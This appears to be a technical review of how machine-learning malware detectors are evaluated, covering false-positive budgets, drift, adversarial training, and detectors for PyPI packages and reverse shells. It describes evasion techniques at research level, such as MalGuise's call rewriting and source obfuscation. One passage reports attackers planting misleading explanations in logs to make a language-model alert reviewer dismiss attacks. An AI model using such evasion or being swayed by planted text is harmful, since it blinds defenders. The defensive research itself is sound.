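An AUT calculated from F1 doesn't hold the FPR fixed. In one experiment, Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55%. Over the four test years, missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 10,409, while false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. With roughly 180,000 harmless apps in the test, the FPR rose from about 1.8% to 6.6%, but the AUT changed only from 0.50 to 0.51.

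False alarms also became more common as the detector aged. Drebin, with its original training data, raised 596 false alarms in the first two test years and 2,605 in the next two. If the first two years contain about as many apps as they did in the 2018 study, the FPR rose from roughly 0.9% to 2.2%. Kan and colleagues saw no obvious decay in the scores for harmless apps, except in one month. Those scores hardly change when the detector still classifies 98% of harmless apps correctly.

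The monthly test periods are too small to measure a low FPR. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 apps in each. If 10% of 1,000 apps are malware, 900 are harmless, so a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% would raise fewer than one false alarm on average.

Regular retraining slows the decline but requires labels. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps, its AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but this meant labeling 201,490 apps. Labeling only the 1% of each month's apps that the detector was least sure about gave an AUT of 0.63.

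### A detector updated every month

AdvDA is a Windows detector designed to adapt to new malware using few labels. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, published in April 2026, Li, Akil and Bertino attacked AdvDA after each monthly update and tried to harden it. They used malware collected between March and December 2024. In each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

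An update and its test work as follows:

1. Take a fixed set of older files, with malware from March to May.
2. Add 500 labeled files, malicious and harmless, drawn at random from the latest month, such as July.
3. Train the detector on both groups.
4. Set the threshold on harmless files held out from the older group.
5. Test the detector on malware from the following month, in this case August.

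The next update replaces the 500 July files with 500 from August. Repeating this through December gives five tests. Li and colleagues chose 500 labels because, with fewer, the threshold for a low FPR was close to the maximum score, so the detector flagged almost nothing as malicious.

AdvDA converts each program to an image and passes it to a network that was first trained on photographs. The network summarizes the image in 512 numbers, from which a classifier decides whether the program is malicious. Meanwhile, a second classifier, the discriminator, tries to tell older files from newer ones using the same numbers. Training minimizes

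$$L_{\text{old}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{new}} + 0.02\,\Omega$$

where the first two terms are the classification errors on older and newer files, and Ω measures how well the discriminator separates the two groups. If the discriminator fails, the 512 numbers describe old and new files in much the same way. What the detector learned from the many older labels then has a better chance of working on new malware.

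### Two very different attacks

One of the attacks in the study, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image directly. The attacker knows the whole model and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the malware score. Li and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. PGD doesn't produce a program, and shifting almost every byte of a real one would generally break it. A successful PGD attack therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that a criminal could exploit it.

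The other attack, MalGuise, produces working malware. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, designed it to change the order in which a detector sees a program's pieces of code run, without changing what the program does. MalGuise replaces an instruction that calls a function with a jump to spare space in the file. There the program makes the original call, runs some instructions that have no effect, and jumps back. A search procedure tries many combinations of calls and filler instructions, checks the detector's score for each, and keeps the most promising, stopping when the score drops below the threshold. In their tests, more than 91% of the altered programs kept their original behavior.

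Ling and colleagues ran MalGuise on 10,000 malicious files at two FPRs, and the choice of FPR made a very large difference for MalConv, the raw-byte detector:

| MalConv's FPR | Clean TPR | MalGuise ASR | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 34.4% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 86.5% | 97.4% | 2% |

The model and the attack are the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from the stricter threshold. Someone who tested MalConv only at an FPR of 1% could conclude that it resists this attack fairly well, but even at 1%, an attacker who used only the 25 most effective types of filler instruction got 98% of the files past it.

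MalGuise succeeded at least 97% of the time against two other detectors, MalGraph and Magic, at both FPRs. It also got between 11% and 75% of altered malware past five commercial antivirus products.

### One set of malware for nine models

Li and colleagues compared the undefended AdvDA with eight hardened versions, two of which they trained on malware altered with MalGuise. One, here called the new-only version, used altered copies of the newer malware and left the older files unchanged. The other, the old-and-new version, used altered copies of both the newer and older malware.

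They trained the remaining six on images altered with PGD, following DART, a defense other researchers developed for photographs. DART (clean) alters only the newer files. DART (adv) and DART (kl) alter both newer and older files but use different goals to decide how to change the older ones. Each comes in two strengths, with pixel changes of up to 2 or 8 steps.

When models detect different malware, their ASRs describe different files, and a model that catches only blatant malware has an advantage. Suppose two invented models each examine the same ten malicious files:

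| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 7 | 3 |
| Evade after alteration | 3 | 0 |
| ASR on the model's own detections | 43% | 0% |
| ASR on the three files that both flag | 0% | 0% |
| Still flagged after the attack | 4 | 3 |

After the attack, P catches one more file than Q and still detects all three of the files that Q flags. Q looks far more robust when each classifier is judged by its own detections, but P's higher ASR comes entirely from malware that Q never detected.

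Li and colleagues therefore attacked only the common set, the malware that all nine models detect at a given FPR. This makes the ASRs comparable, but they can't replace the clean TPR. For example, P and Q have the same ASR on the common set, although P detects more malware with or without an attack.

### The lowest attack success rate and the lowest detection

The results below are averages over the five monthly tests and three target FPRs (0.5%, 1% and 2%). Detection under MalGuise is calculated from these averages. The PGD column shows results for the stronger attack, which allows changes of up to 8 steps.

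| Version | Clean TPR | MalGuise ASR | Detection under MalGuise | PGD ASR | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.3% | 12.9% | 61% | 100% | 0.24 |
| MalGuise, new-only | 70.0% | 5.1% | 66% | 100% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old-and-new | 31.3% | 3.2% | 30% | 100% | 18.40 |
| DART (clean), 2 steps | 68.4% | 15.0% | 58% | 99.9% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 2 steps | 66.6% | 13.8% | 57% | 75.9% | 0.90 |
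| DART (kl), 2 steps | 69.0% | 11.6% | 61% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| DART (clean), 8 steps | 58.8% | 14.1% | 51% | 79.5% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), 8 steps | 57.5% | 10.2% | 52% | 12.1% | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), 8 steps | 60.1% | 14.8% | 51% | 15.6% | 1.08 |

The old-and-new version has the lowest MalGuise ASR, but it detects the least malware under attack, about 30% compared with 61% for the undefended detector. It also misses more than twice as much unaltered malware as the undefended detector, which is therefore the better choice for any mix of altered and unaltered malware. Li and colleagues recommend the new-only version, which loses almost no clean TPR and takes about half an hour longer per update.

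They attribute the old-and-new version's poor detection to its older training malware, which no longer resembled either ordinary old malware or new malware. Altered copies had replaced the originals. Lucas and colleagues, by contrast, kept unaltered files in every training batch when they hardened MalConv. Mixing altered and unaltered files might have worked better here too, though altering the older malware would still have taken nearly 18 hours per update.

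The detection figures are rough because the ASR covers only the common sets. If each test used all of its month's malware, those sets contained 4% to 45% of it, about 20% on average. They consist of the malware that even the weakest model detects, which is probably the hardest to hide, so MalGuise might succeed much more often on the rest.

Even so, the old-and-new version's last place against MalGuise looks fairly secure. The new-only version detects about 70% of malware, and roughly 50 of those 70 points come from files outside the common sets, which were not attacked. Even if the old-and-new version lost nothing outside the common sets, MalGuise would have to evade the new-only version on more than three quarters of these detected files before the two versions drew level. The new-only version's five-point lead over the undefended detector is less certain, because it depends on how both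 would do if the untested files were attacked.

MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time against the undefended detector, which is surprising given its results against MalGraph and Magic. An easy common set could explain only part of this, because MalGuise succeeded over 90% of the time on the same set, at the 1% threshold, when Li and colleagues ran it against the MalConv model that its developers had supplied. They think the image network is insensitive to small, scattered changes in a program.

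### Robustness to one attack did not carry over

PGD attacks succeeded every time against both versions trained on MalGuise alterations, just as they did against the undefended detector. PGD training did not reliably help against MalGuise either. The six DART versions had MalGuise ASRs between 10% and 15%, compared with 13% for the undefended detector. These differences are small compared with the month-to-month standard deviation, which was 7 to 14 percentage points for the DART versions.

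Even among PGD attacks, protection depended on the size of the changes. When DART (adv) was trained with changes of up to 2 steps, a 2-step attack succeeded only 3% of the time, but an 8-step attack succeeded 76% of the time. Training with 8 steps cut the 8-step attack's success rate to 12% but reduced the clean TPR from 70% to 58%.

Altering the older files helped against PGD but not against MalGuise. In the 2-step attack, the ASR was 29% when training altered only the newer files and 3% to 4% when it altered both groups, and the clean TPR was nearly the same. Li and colleagues suggest that PGD changes follow patterns common to many files, while MalGuise changes depend on the individual program.

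Adversarial training might also prepare a detector for future malware, since malware authors change their files to avoid detection. Pendlebury and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as an artificial worst case of concept drift. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on EMBER and on files received by the antivirus company Avast. They repeatedly trained on several periods and tested on the next, comparing each adversarially trained model with one retrained on the same periods without adversarial training.

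Adversarial training made the models more robust to attack but was generally a poor predictor of future malware. An attack algorithm searches for any change that fools the model, including changes that no malware author makes. Bošanský and colleagues had more success with generative networks that learned how particular malware families had changed in the past and applied similar changes to current files. In some cases this raised the TPR on Avast's data by up to 10%, but the gain on EMBER was minor.

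### A threshold set by ten harmless files

Li, Akil and Bertino ordered the malware in their study strictly by time, but they couldn't do the same for the 16,000 harmless files, which had no collection dates. These files came from clean installations of Windows 8, 10 and 11 and from common applications. Li and colleagues assumed that harmless software stays the same over time. They put half of the files in the older group and split the other half between training and testing for the newer group.

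This arrangement can't satisfy the second *TESSERACT* rule, which requires malicious and harmless files to come from the same period. It may also make detection easier than in practice, a problem Holt and Raff's team had when they used files from a clean Windows installation. The common applications in this study should reduce that problem, but they are still a narrow sample of what people install.

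The threshold comes from the older group's harmless test files. If these follow the same 75/25 split as the older malware, there are about 2,000 of them, and an FPR of 0.5% corresponds to ten files. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from 0.24% to 0.92%, even if harmless software never changes. At the company with a million files a day, that is between 2,400 and 9,200 false alarms a day. Li and colleagues don't report the realized FPR on the newer group's harmless test files, which should number about 4,000.

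At an FPR of 0.1%, only two files would set the threshold, which is too few for a useful test under the sample-size rule given earlier. The results therefore don't show whether AdvDA resists MalGuise at a strict threshold. MalConv's collapse between 1% and 0.1% is a reason to doubt that it does, although the two detectors are very different.

Some of the common sets are also small:

| Test month | Files at 0.5% FPR | Files at 1% FPR | Files at 2% FPR |
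|---|---|---|---|
| August | 97 | 270 | 453 |
| September | 54 | 188 | 317 |
| October | 85 | 332 | 482 |
| November | 257 | 331 | 541 |
| December | 130 | 224 | 359 |

If 3 of the 54 September files evaded a model, its ASR would be 5.6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 15%. The old-and-new version had the lowest MalGuise ASR in 12 of the 15 month and FPR combinations, so its small lead over the new-only version is fairly consistent. But a two-point difference in ASR matters little compared with a 39-point difference in clean TPR.

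The weakest model also largely determines which files the other models are tested on. Without the old-and-new version, the common sets would probably be larger and include malware that is easier to hide. The other eight models might then have higher ASRs, even though they hadn't changed.

### When harmless software changes

Other evidence conflicts with the assumption that harmless software stays the same. *ADAPT* (2025) lists updates to programming interfaces and new functions in harmless apps among the causes of concept drift. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) describes detectors trained on apps from 2012 to 2015 and tested on apps from 2016 to 2019. Most raised more false alarms and missed more malware on the newer apps.

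The realized FPR also changes over time on Windows. Canale fixed a threshold for an FPR of 0.1% and applied it to successive months of BODMAS. The realized FPR ranged from 0.05% to 0.62%. For the company with a million files a day, that threshold would produce 500 daily false alarms in the best month and 6,200 in the worst. Bošanský and colleagues also set thresholds on validation data and found that the realized FPR was significantly higher in some later periods.

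Drift of this kind can weaken a defense even if the attack stays the same. If new harmless files score higher, the operator must either raise the threshold and lose robustness or leave it unchanged and get more false alarms, as after training on large Kreuk alterations.

An aging test could measure this effect by recording the realized FPR each month, then repeating the attacks with the threshold reset to meet the target FPR. Li, Akil and Bertino's test can't show it because they drew every month's harmless files from the same undated pool.

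### A method that reports gains on every measure

*Density Boosts Everything* (Tian, Kong and colleagues, NDSS 2025) reports that one method improved accuracy, robustness and durability. It attributes many weaknesses of malware detectors to rare feature values. In EMBER, for instance, very few files have a count above 1,607 for one feature related to the Windows registry, and a model is highly likely to classify the malicious ones as harmless. Attackers can exploit such errors, and new malware can trigger them by accident.

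The method first merges or bundles rare values until every remaining value is reasonably common. During training, it then writes the less common values into randomly chosen features so the model learns not to rely on them.

Tian and colleagues did not set their detectors to a common FPR, but they report the resulting FPRs on the EMBER2017 test set, which has 100,000 harmless and 100,000 malicious files. The last column is the AUT on SOREL-20M files from January 2018 onward.

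| Model | FPR | False alarms | Missed malware | AUT on SOREL-20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.44% | 442 | 958 | 0.929 |
| Network with the full method | 0.38% | 381 | 642 | 0.951 |
| Boosted trees | 0.26% | 258 | 799 | 0.947 |

On EMBER, the full method misses less malware and raises fewer false alarms than the ordinary network, so its higher detection rate does not come from extra false alarms. Boosted trees miss more malware than the full method but raise a third fewer false alarms, so either model might do better at the same FPR. There are no FPRs for SOREL-20M, so the improvement in durability there could partly reflect a change in the number of false alarms.

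The method improves robustness most against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants doctored examples in the training data. When the doctored files equaled 1% of the harmless training set, the method cut one such attack's success rate from 99.99% to 23.7%. Tian and colleagues call the method's benefit against evasion "marginal". GAMMA, an evasion attack that adds content from harmless programs, succeeded more than 60% of the time against every model they tested.

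Combining the method with PAD-SMA, the defense that adds a second detector for altered files, reduced GAMMA's success rate to 26%, but MAB-Malware still succeeded 81% of the time. The combination also set aside 3% of its inputs as suspicious. If it set aside the same share of harmless files at the million-file company, about 30,000 a day would need further analysis, nearly eight times the false alarms implied by an FPR of 0.38%.

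Tian and colleagues also tested evasion and aging separately. They measured aging on unaltered malware from 2018 and 2019, and ran the evasion attacks on 1,000 files from another collection without tracking the results over time. Their gains in durability and robustness therefore don't show how well the detector would resist an attack a year after training.

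## Malicious packages and reverse shells: detectors built to an alarm budget

A few recent detectors of malicious software packages and malicious commands in company logs are designed around the number of alarms people have time to review. The tolerable false-positive rate ranges from 0.001% for one team to 10% for another.

### Twenty minutes a week

Programmers install add-on packages for Python from a public repository called the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can upload a package, and some packages steal passwords or let an intruder in. PyPI began a trial of automatic malware checks in 2020, but its administrators switched them off two years later. To find out what the administrators would have accepted, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from the PyPI maintainer community and one academic researcher for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*.

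The interviewees said that an administrator will spend about 20 minutes a week on reports of malware, and that checking one takes about a minute. PyPI was receiving about 20,000 releases a week, and administrators were removing about 20 malicious packages. Suppose reviewers can check *C* alarms a week, and *M* malicious and *N* harmless releases arrive. Real and false alarms both take time, so

$$\text{TPR} \times M + \text{FPR} \times N \le C \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{FPR} \le \frac{C - \text{TPR} \times M}{N}$$

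PyPI's 20 minutes would allow an FPR of 0.1% if real alarms took no time to check. If a detector catches half of the 20 malicious packages, checking those takes ten minutes, and the remaining ten allow an FPR of 0.05%. If it catches all 20, no time is left for false alarms.

The maintainers wanted a much lower rate than this, at most 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks. Outside researchers and security companies already scan PyPI and discard the false alarms before reporting anything, so a detector that raises many false alarms would add little. But the maintainers would accept a detector that misses a lot of malware, because they mainly want to clear out frequent, low-effort attacks. These limits come from only three interviews, although fewer than ten people worked directly on scanning PyPI for malware.

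The tools available in 2022 raised far more false alarms than the limits allow. When Vu and colleagues ran PyPI's own checks on installation scripts alone, the checks flagged 59% of malicious packages and 15% of randomly chosen harmless ones. At 20,000 releases a week, a 15% FPR would produce about 3,000 false alarms and 50 hours of reviewing each week. When run on all Python files, the checks flagged 86% of malicious packages and 94% of the most popular harmless ones.

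### A package detector under attack

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built a detector that both companies and PyPI's maintainers could use, each with their own threshold. It is a boosted-tree model that uses counts and statistics, such as how often the code calls functions that open network connections and how random its text looks. They first trained and tested it by cross-validation on MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages.

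Their attack rewrites a package's source code without changing what it does. It disguises text such as web addresses, renames functions, adds useless code and writes function calls in unusual but equivalent forms. A search procedure tries combinations of these changes to find those that lower the detector's score most. For adversarial training, they added some of the altered packages to the training data. They then ran the search again against the hardened model, which is a fairer test than reusing packages altered to fool the old one.

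They also ran both models on every release with source code that appeared on PyPI during two periods. The autumn trial covered 122,398 releases over 80 days in late 2024, of which 354 were malicious. The spring trial covered 91,949 releases over 37 days in 2025, of which 216 were malicious. All the detection rates below are at an FPR of about 1%.

| Test | Training data | Baseline | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
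| MalwareBench, unaltered | MalwareBench | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| MalwareBench, altered | MalwareBench | 24.3% | 86.8% |
| Autumn trial | MalwareBench | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Spring trial | MalwareBench | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| Spring trial | MalwareBench and autumn releases | 77.3% | 83.3% |

Hardening raised detection of altered packages by 62 percentage points without reducing detection of unaltered ones. Each of the five test sets had only about 670 harmless packages, so the threshold depended on about seven of them, but the resulting sampling error can't explain such a large gain. A more serious limitation is that the test used the same kinds of alteration as the training.

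### Why the gain on live data was so small

In the autumn trial, the hardened model caught 246 malicious packages and the baseline 242, a gain of 1.1 points. This is compatible with the 62-point gain in the laboratory if very few live packages had gone through anything like the laboratory attack. Suppose a share *a* of the live malware had, and the rest was like unaltered MalwareBench malware. The overall gain in percentage points would be

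$$62.5a + 0.4(1-a)$$

For this to equal 1.1, *a* must be about 1%.

Real malware uses disguises, but mostly simple ones. At least one of the two models caught 254 of the malicious packages. Of these, 66 showed some form of the disguises that the attack uses, and only 31 used more than one technique. The baseline caught 59 of the 66, and the hardened model caught 65. The packages' creators probably wanted to hide from human readers and simple scanning rules, whereas the laboratory attack searched for the combination of disguises that worked best against the model it targeted. The 100 malicious packages that both models missed may also include disguised ones.

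Even the gain of four packages is uncertain. The hardened model caught 12 packages that the baseline missed and missed 8 that the baseline caught, and 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. Montaruli and colleagues also used the autumn data to choose what share of the altered packages to include in training. They tried ten shares, from 10% to 100%, and chose 20% because it did best. The other nine hardened models each caught fewer malicious packages than the baseline. The one trained on all the altered packages caught only 146. MalConv similarly got worse at detecting ordinary malware when Lucas and colleagues trained it on large alterations.

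The spring trial is better evidence because it played no part in choosing the 20%. Hardening added 6 detections when the models had trained only on MalwareBench and 13 when they had also trained on the autumn releases. Those releases helped more than hardening did, adding 20 detections to the baseline and 27 to the hardened model. The 13 extra detections may be weaker evidence than they look, because attackers often upload several nearly identical packages. At a stricter threshold, 87 of the 92 packages the detector caught belonged to 22 campaigns, so one or two campaigns could account for most of the gain.

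The laboratory test is still relevant because the live trials measured how the model does against attackers who weren't trying to evade it. If PyPI adopted the detector, attackers would have a reason to evade it, and they could practice on the published code before uploading anything.

### One model for PyPI and for a company

For PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues set the hardened model's threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. The table shows the model's results in the spring trial at four settings. The last column counts all alarms, real and false, and also equals the reviewing time in minutes if each alarm takes one minute to review.

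| Target FPR | False alarms in 37 days | Malicious packages caught | TPR | Alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 91% | 1,769 |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 83% | 182 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 43% | 33 |
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 36% | 21 |

They conclude that the 0.1% setting fits PyPI's budget of 20 minutes a week, because reviewing the false alarms takes about 15. But maintainers also want to look at each malicious package before removing it, which brings the total to 33 minutes. Some of these real alarms would replace reports that maintainers get anyway, so the added work would be somewhat less. The 0.05% setting almost exactly fits the budget but loses 15 of the 92 detections.

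Neither setting comes close to the 0.001% false-positive rate the maintainers asked for, which would have allowed one false alarm in the whole trial. There is no published TPR at that rate. Showing that a detector stays below 0.001% would take about four months of uploads with no false alarms.

A company can tolerate a much higher FPR because it checks only the packages it uses. One large software company supplied a list of 584 packages, which had 1,596 releases during the same 37 days. With the threshold set for an FPR of 10%, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.2 a day. At the 1% setting, it would have raised two over the whole period.

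The company's packages included no attacks during the trial, so the TPR there is unknown. The 91% from PyPI may not apply. Most attacks on PyPI are probably new packages that are malicious throughout. An attack on a package the company already uses would probably hide a little malicious code in a large, established program, which might hardly change the counts for the whole package.

The 46 false alarms give a realized FPR of 2.9%, far below the 10% target. Established packages may look less suspicious than the average upload, and Montaruli and colleagues had trained the detector on the better-rated harmless packages from the autumn. They do not say which data they used to set the thresholds. In the autumn trial, all eleven models raised between 1,210 and 1,220 false alarms, where 1,220 is 1% of the harmless releases. Thresholds chosen on earlier data would be unlikely to come so close to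 1% for all eleven models, so the published counts probably use thresholds set on the trial data. That makes the comparison of baseline and hardened models fair, but an operator would see the realized FPR vary more.

*MalGuard* (2025) reports even fewer false alarms in a live trial, which scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025. The detector raised 144 alarms, or about 26 a week. Of these, 113 were real and 31 were false, which gives an FPR of about 0.05%. Most of the false alarms were test demos that used suspicious functions harmlessly. The number of malicious packages it missed is unknown, so these counts don't show whether it detects more than Montaruli and colleagues' model at a similar FPR.

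Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* that their detector, PyGuard, was 98.3% accurate on obfuscated code and found 219 previously unknown malicious packages in real use. In a laboratory comparison, it produced two false positives, while existing tools produced about 2,000. These figures don't show how many alarms reviewers had to check to find the 219 packages.

### Reverse shells at one false alarm in 100,000

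A reverse shell is a command that makes a compromised computer connect to an intruder's machine and accept instructions from it. These commands use ordinary system tools, so they look a lot like an administrator's work. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) built detectors for them and measured detection at an FPR of 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 benign commands.

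The harmless commands came from the logs of about 50,000 Linux computers in a company network. Two hours of logs gave 266,000 distinct commands for training, and two hours from a month later gave 235,000 for testing. Real reverse shells are scarce, so Trizna and colleagues generated about the same number of malicious commands from templates. They filled the blanks in each template with different addresses, file names and other details, some taken from the company's logs. They used 70% of the templates for training and the rest for testing.

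| Model | Accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 99.98% | 99.94% |
| Convolutional network | 97.36% | 99.59% |
| Random forest | 98.43% | 84.07% |
| Transformer with attention pooling | 97.56% | 0% |
| Boosted trees, without the synthetic variety | 50.20% | 7.12% |

The first four models all have a ROC AUC of at least 99.99%, yet one of them detects nothing at this FPR. The model in the last row was trained on only one default version of each template, so the jump from 7% to 99.94% shows the value of varied training examples. Adversarial training was a separate experiment.

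In that experiment, the attacker could not see the detector's scores and altered commands at random. One attack put harmless text in front of the malicious command, and boosted trees still detected at least 93% of the altered commands. Another rewrote parts of the command in equivalent forms, and at full strength it reduced detection by boosted trees and the convolutional network to zero. Against both attacks combined at full strength, the best model without adversarial training detected 39%. Trizna and colleagues report that the attacks had little effect after adversarial training.

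They measured all of this as accuracy, without fixing the FPR, and did not report the hardened models' TPR at 0.001% FPR, with or without an attack. How much hardening lowers the TPR at that FPR is therefore unknown. The drop could be large, since only two or three harmless commands determine the threshold. The trained models are public, including the hardened ones, so a company with its own logs could measure the drop.

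Hardening also changed what the boosted trees rely on. The ordinary version relies mostly on signs of an attack, such as the punctuation of a network address, while the hardened version relies heavily on signs of the company's everyday activity. Trizna and colleagues consider this more stable, but an intruder who had seen the company's logs could imitate that activity. The simulated attackers in their study took harmless text only from public sources. False alarms might also increase when the company's everyday activity changes.

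An FPR of 0.001% on 235,000 harmless commands corresponds to two false alarms. If exactly two occurred, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.0001% to 0.003%. Even a detector with no false alarms on this test could have a true rate slightly above 0.001%. The paper also reports TPRs at an FPR of 0.0001%, at which the test set would produce a quarter of a false alarm on average.

The malicious test set is weaker than its size suggests. The paper lists fewer than 40 templates, so all 235,000 malicious test commands come from roughly a dozen, and several templates differ by only one function. *SENTINEL* (2026), which presents a detector for Windows command lines, corrects for this problem and estimates that one of its test sets is equivalent to only about 50 independent attacks. It reports a TPR of 82% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 70% for a standard language model.

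Whether a false-positive rate of 0.001% is low enough depends on what the detector scores. The company's Linux computers produced about 12 million events a day, so scoring every event would produce about 120 false alarms a day. Scoring only the distinct commands in each two-hour period would produce about 28. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 20 hours a day in the first case and just under five in the second.

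### A threshold measured in tickets

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang et al., 2025) describes detectors that Google's security team uses to look for reverse shells and other attacks on tens of thousands of the company's systems. An engineer chooses how many tickets analysts should receive each day, rather than choosing an FPR. After every retraining, the system runs the new model on past logs and picks a threshold that would have produced about that many tickets while also separating the labeled training examples well. The past logs don't need labels because nearly everything in them is harmless.

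Loose text-matching rules first cut 250 billion log events a day to 70,000 possible reverse shells. The classifier flags about five of these a day, and merging duplicates leaves an average of 0.48 tickets, or about one every two days. Even if all five were false alarms, the classifier's FPR would be about 0.007% on the commands it sees, or two in 100 billion as a share of all events. If the classifier ran on every event instead, an FPR of 0.001% would produce 2.5 million false alarms a day.

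The detector also has to stay within its alarm quota as the logs change. Momeni and colleagues ran two versions of the reverse-shell model on a year of distinct commands. The version they never retrained found 43 real cases and raised 107 false alarms. The version they retrained daily on analysts' verdicts found the same 43 cases and ten more, with 30 false alarms. It is unknown how many attacks both versions missed, or how many the loose rules filtered out. The researchers did not test evasion.

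A fixed limit on daily false alarms requires a lower FPR as a company grows. Canale measured this effect in a simulation of a large technology company's logs, where analysts could handle ten false alarms a day. With about 415,000 events a day, that limit corresponds to an FPR of 0.0024%. With ten times as many computers, the share of attacks detected at the same limit of ten false alarms fell by half.

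The simulation also provides alarm counts and a robustness test for a complete system. A language model reviewed some of the alerts, under fixed rules that sent the most serious ones straight to analysts. The system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day in the first three simulated companies, and 57% in three new ones. It kept only 17% of attacks of types held out from tuning. Attackers who wrote misleading explanations into the logs failed to get any of seven targeted attacks dismissed, but with so few attempts, their true success rate could be as high as 41%. On a set of real login records, Canale's detectors found the intruders within the alarm limit only once.

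Alarms from real deployments can also be hard to classify as true or false. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors employees' sessions with AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of its alarms malicious and 49% false. The other 17% were genuine detections of harmless activity, mostly the company's own security staff testing its defenses. The system's precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether those detections count as true positives.

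### From the sandbox to users' machines

The package detector's TPR fell from 95% on MalwareBench to about 69% on live uploads, at the same 1% FPR and without anyone attacking the model. An earlier study, *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger drop for behavioral detectors, which judge a program by what it does while running. Researchers usually train and test these detectors in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running malware safely, but this study tested them on recordings of programs that ran on real users' machines.

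An antivirus company had made about a million such recordings in over 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The recordings cover about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs that the product's earlier checks could not classify. For comparison, Kaya and colleagues collected recordings from two commercial sandboxes. They used a temporal split and reported every TPR at an FPR of 1%. The last column shows results after they adjusted training to reduce the problems they had found.

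| Trained on | Tested on | TPR | TPR after adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | not reported |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | about 17% | about 22% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | about 49% | about 52% |

Part of the drop comes from malware that was harder to detect, because earlier checks had already removed the easy cases. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to that on users' machines, the TPR on that test fell from 93% to 63%. The harmless programs on users' machines were also harder to classify. Many were updates to Microsoft Defender, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does. The model's average score for these updates was about two and a half times its average for harmless programs overall.

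The other main cause is that programs behave differently in a sandbox. Some malware detects the sandbox and stops early, so the models learned to treat very short recordings as suspicious. On users' machines, short recordings are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. The models also picked up more than 100 quirks of individual sandboxes, such as traces of preinstalled apps found only in recordings of malware.

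Even the 17% is optimistic, because Kaya and colleagues chose the best model settings using test recordings from users' machines, which a developer with only sandbox data could not do. When they chose settings by sandbox results instead, the same type of model detected between 8% and 14%. The thresholds also came from the test data. With about 8,100 harmless test programs, an FPR of 0.1% would have allowed only eight false alarms, so the results give little evidence about detection at stricter FPR limits.

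The recordings are from 2018 and cover only one company's customers. An antivirus company with more data might do better than 52%. Kaya and colleagues did not test evasion but expect their models to be vulnerable to it.

A low TPR at this stage has a limited effect on total detection, because the detector receives only the samples that earlier checks let through. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a product whose first checks catch 95% of malware and whose behavioral detector catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioral detector caught only 49% of the rest, the rate they measured, the total would still be 97.5%, but two and a half times as much malware would get through.
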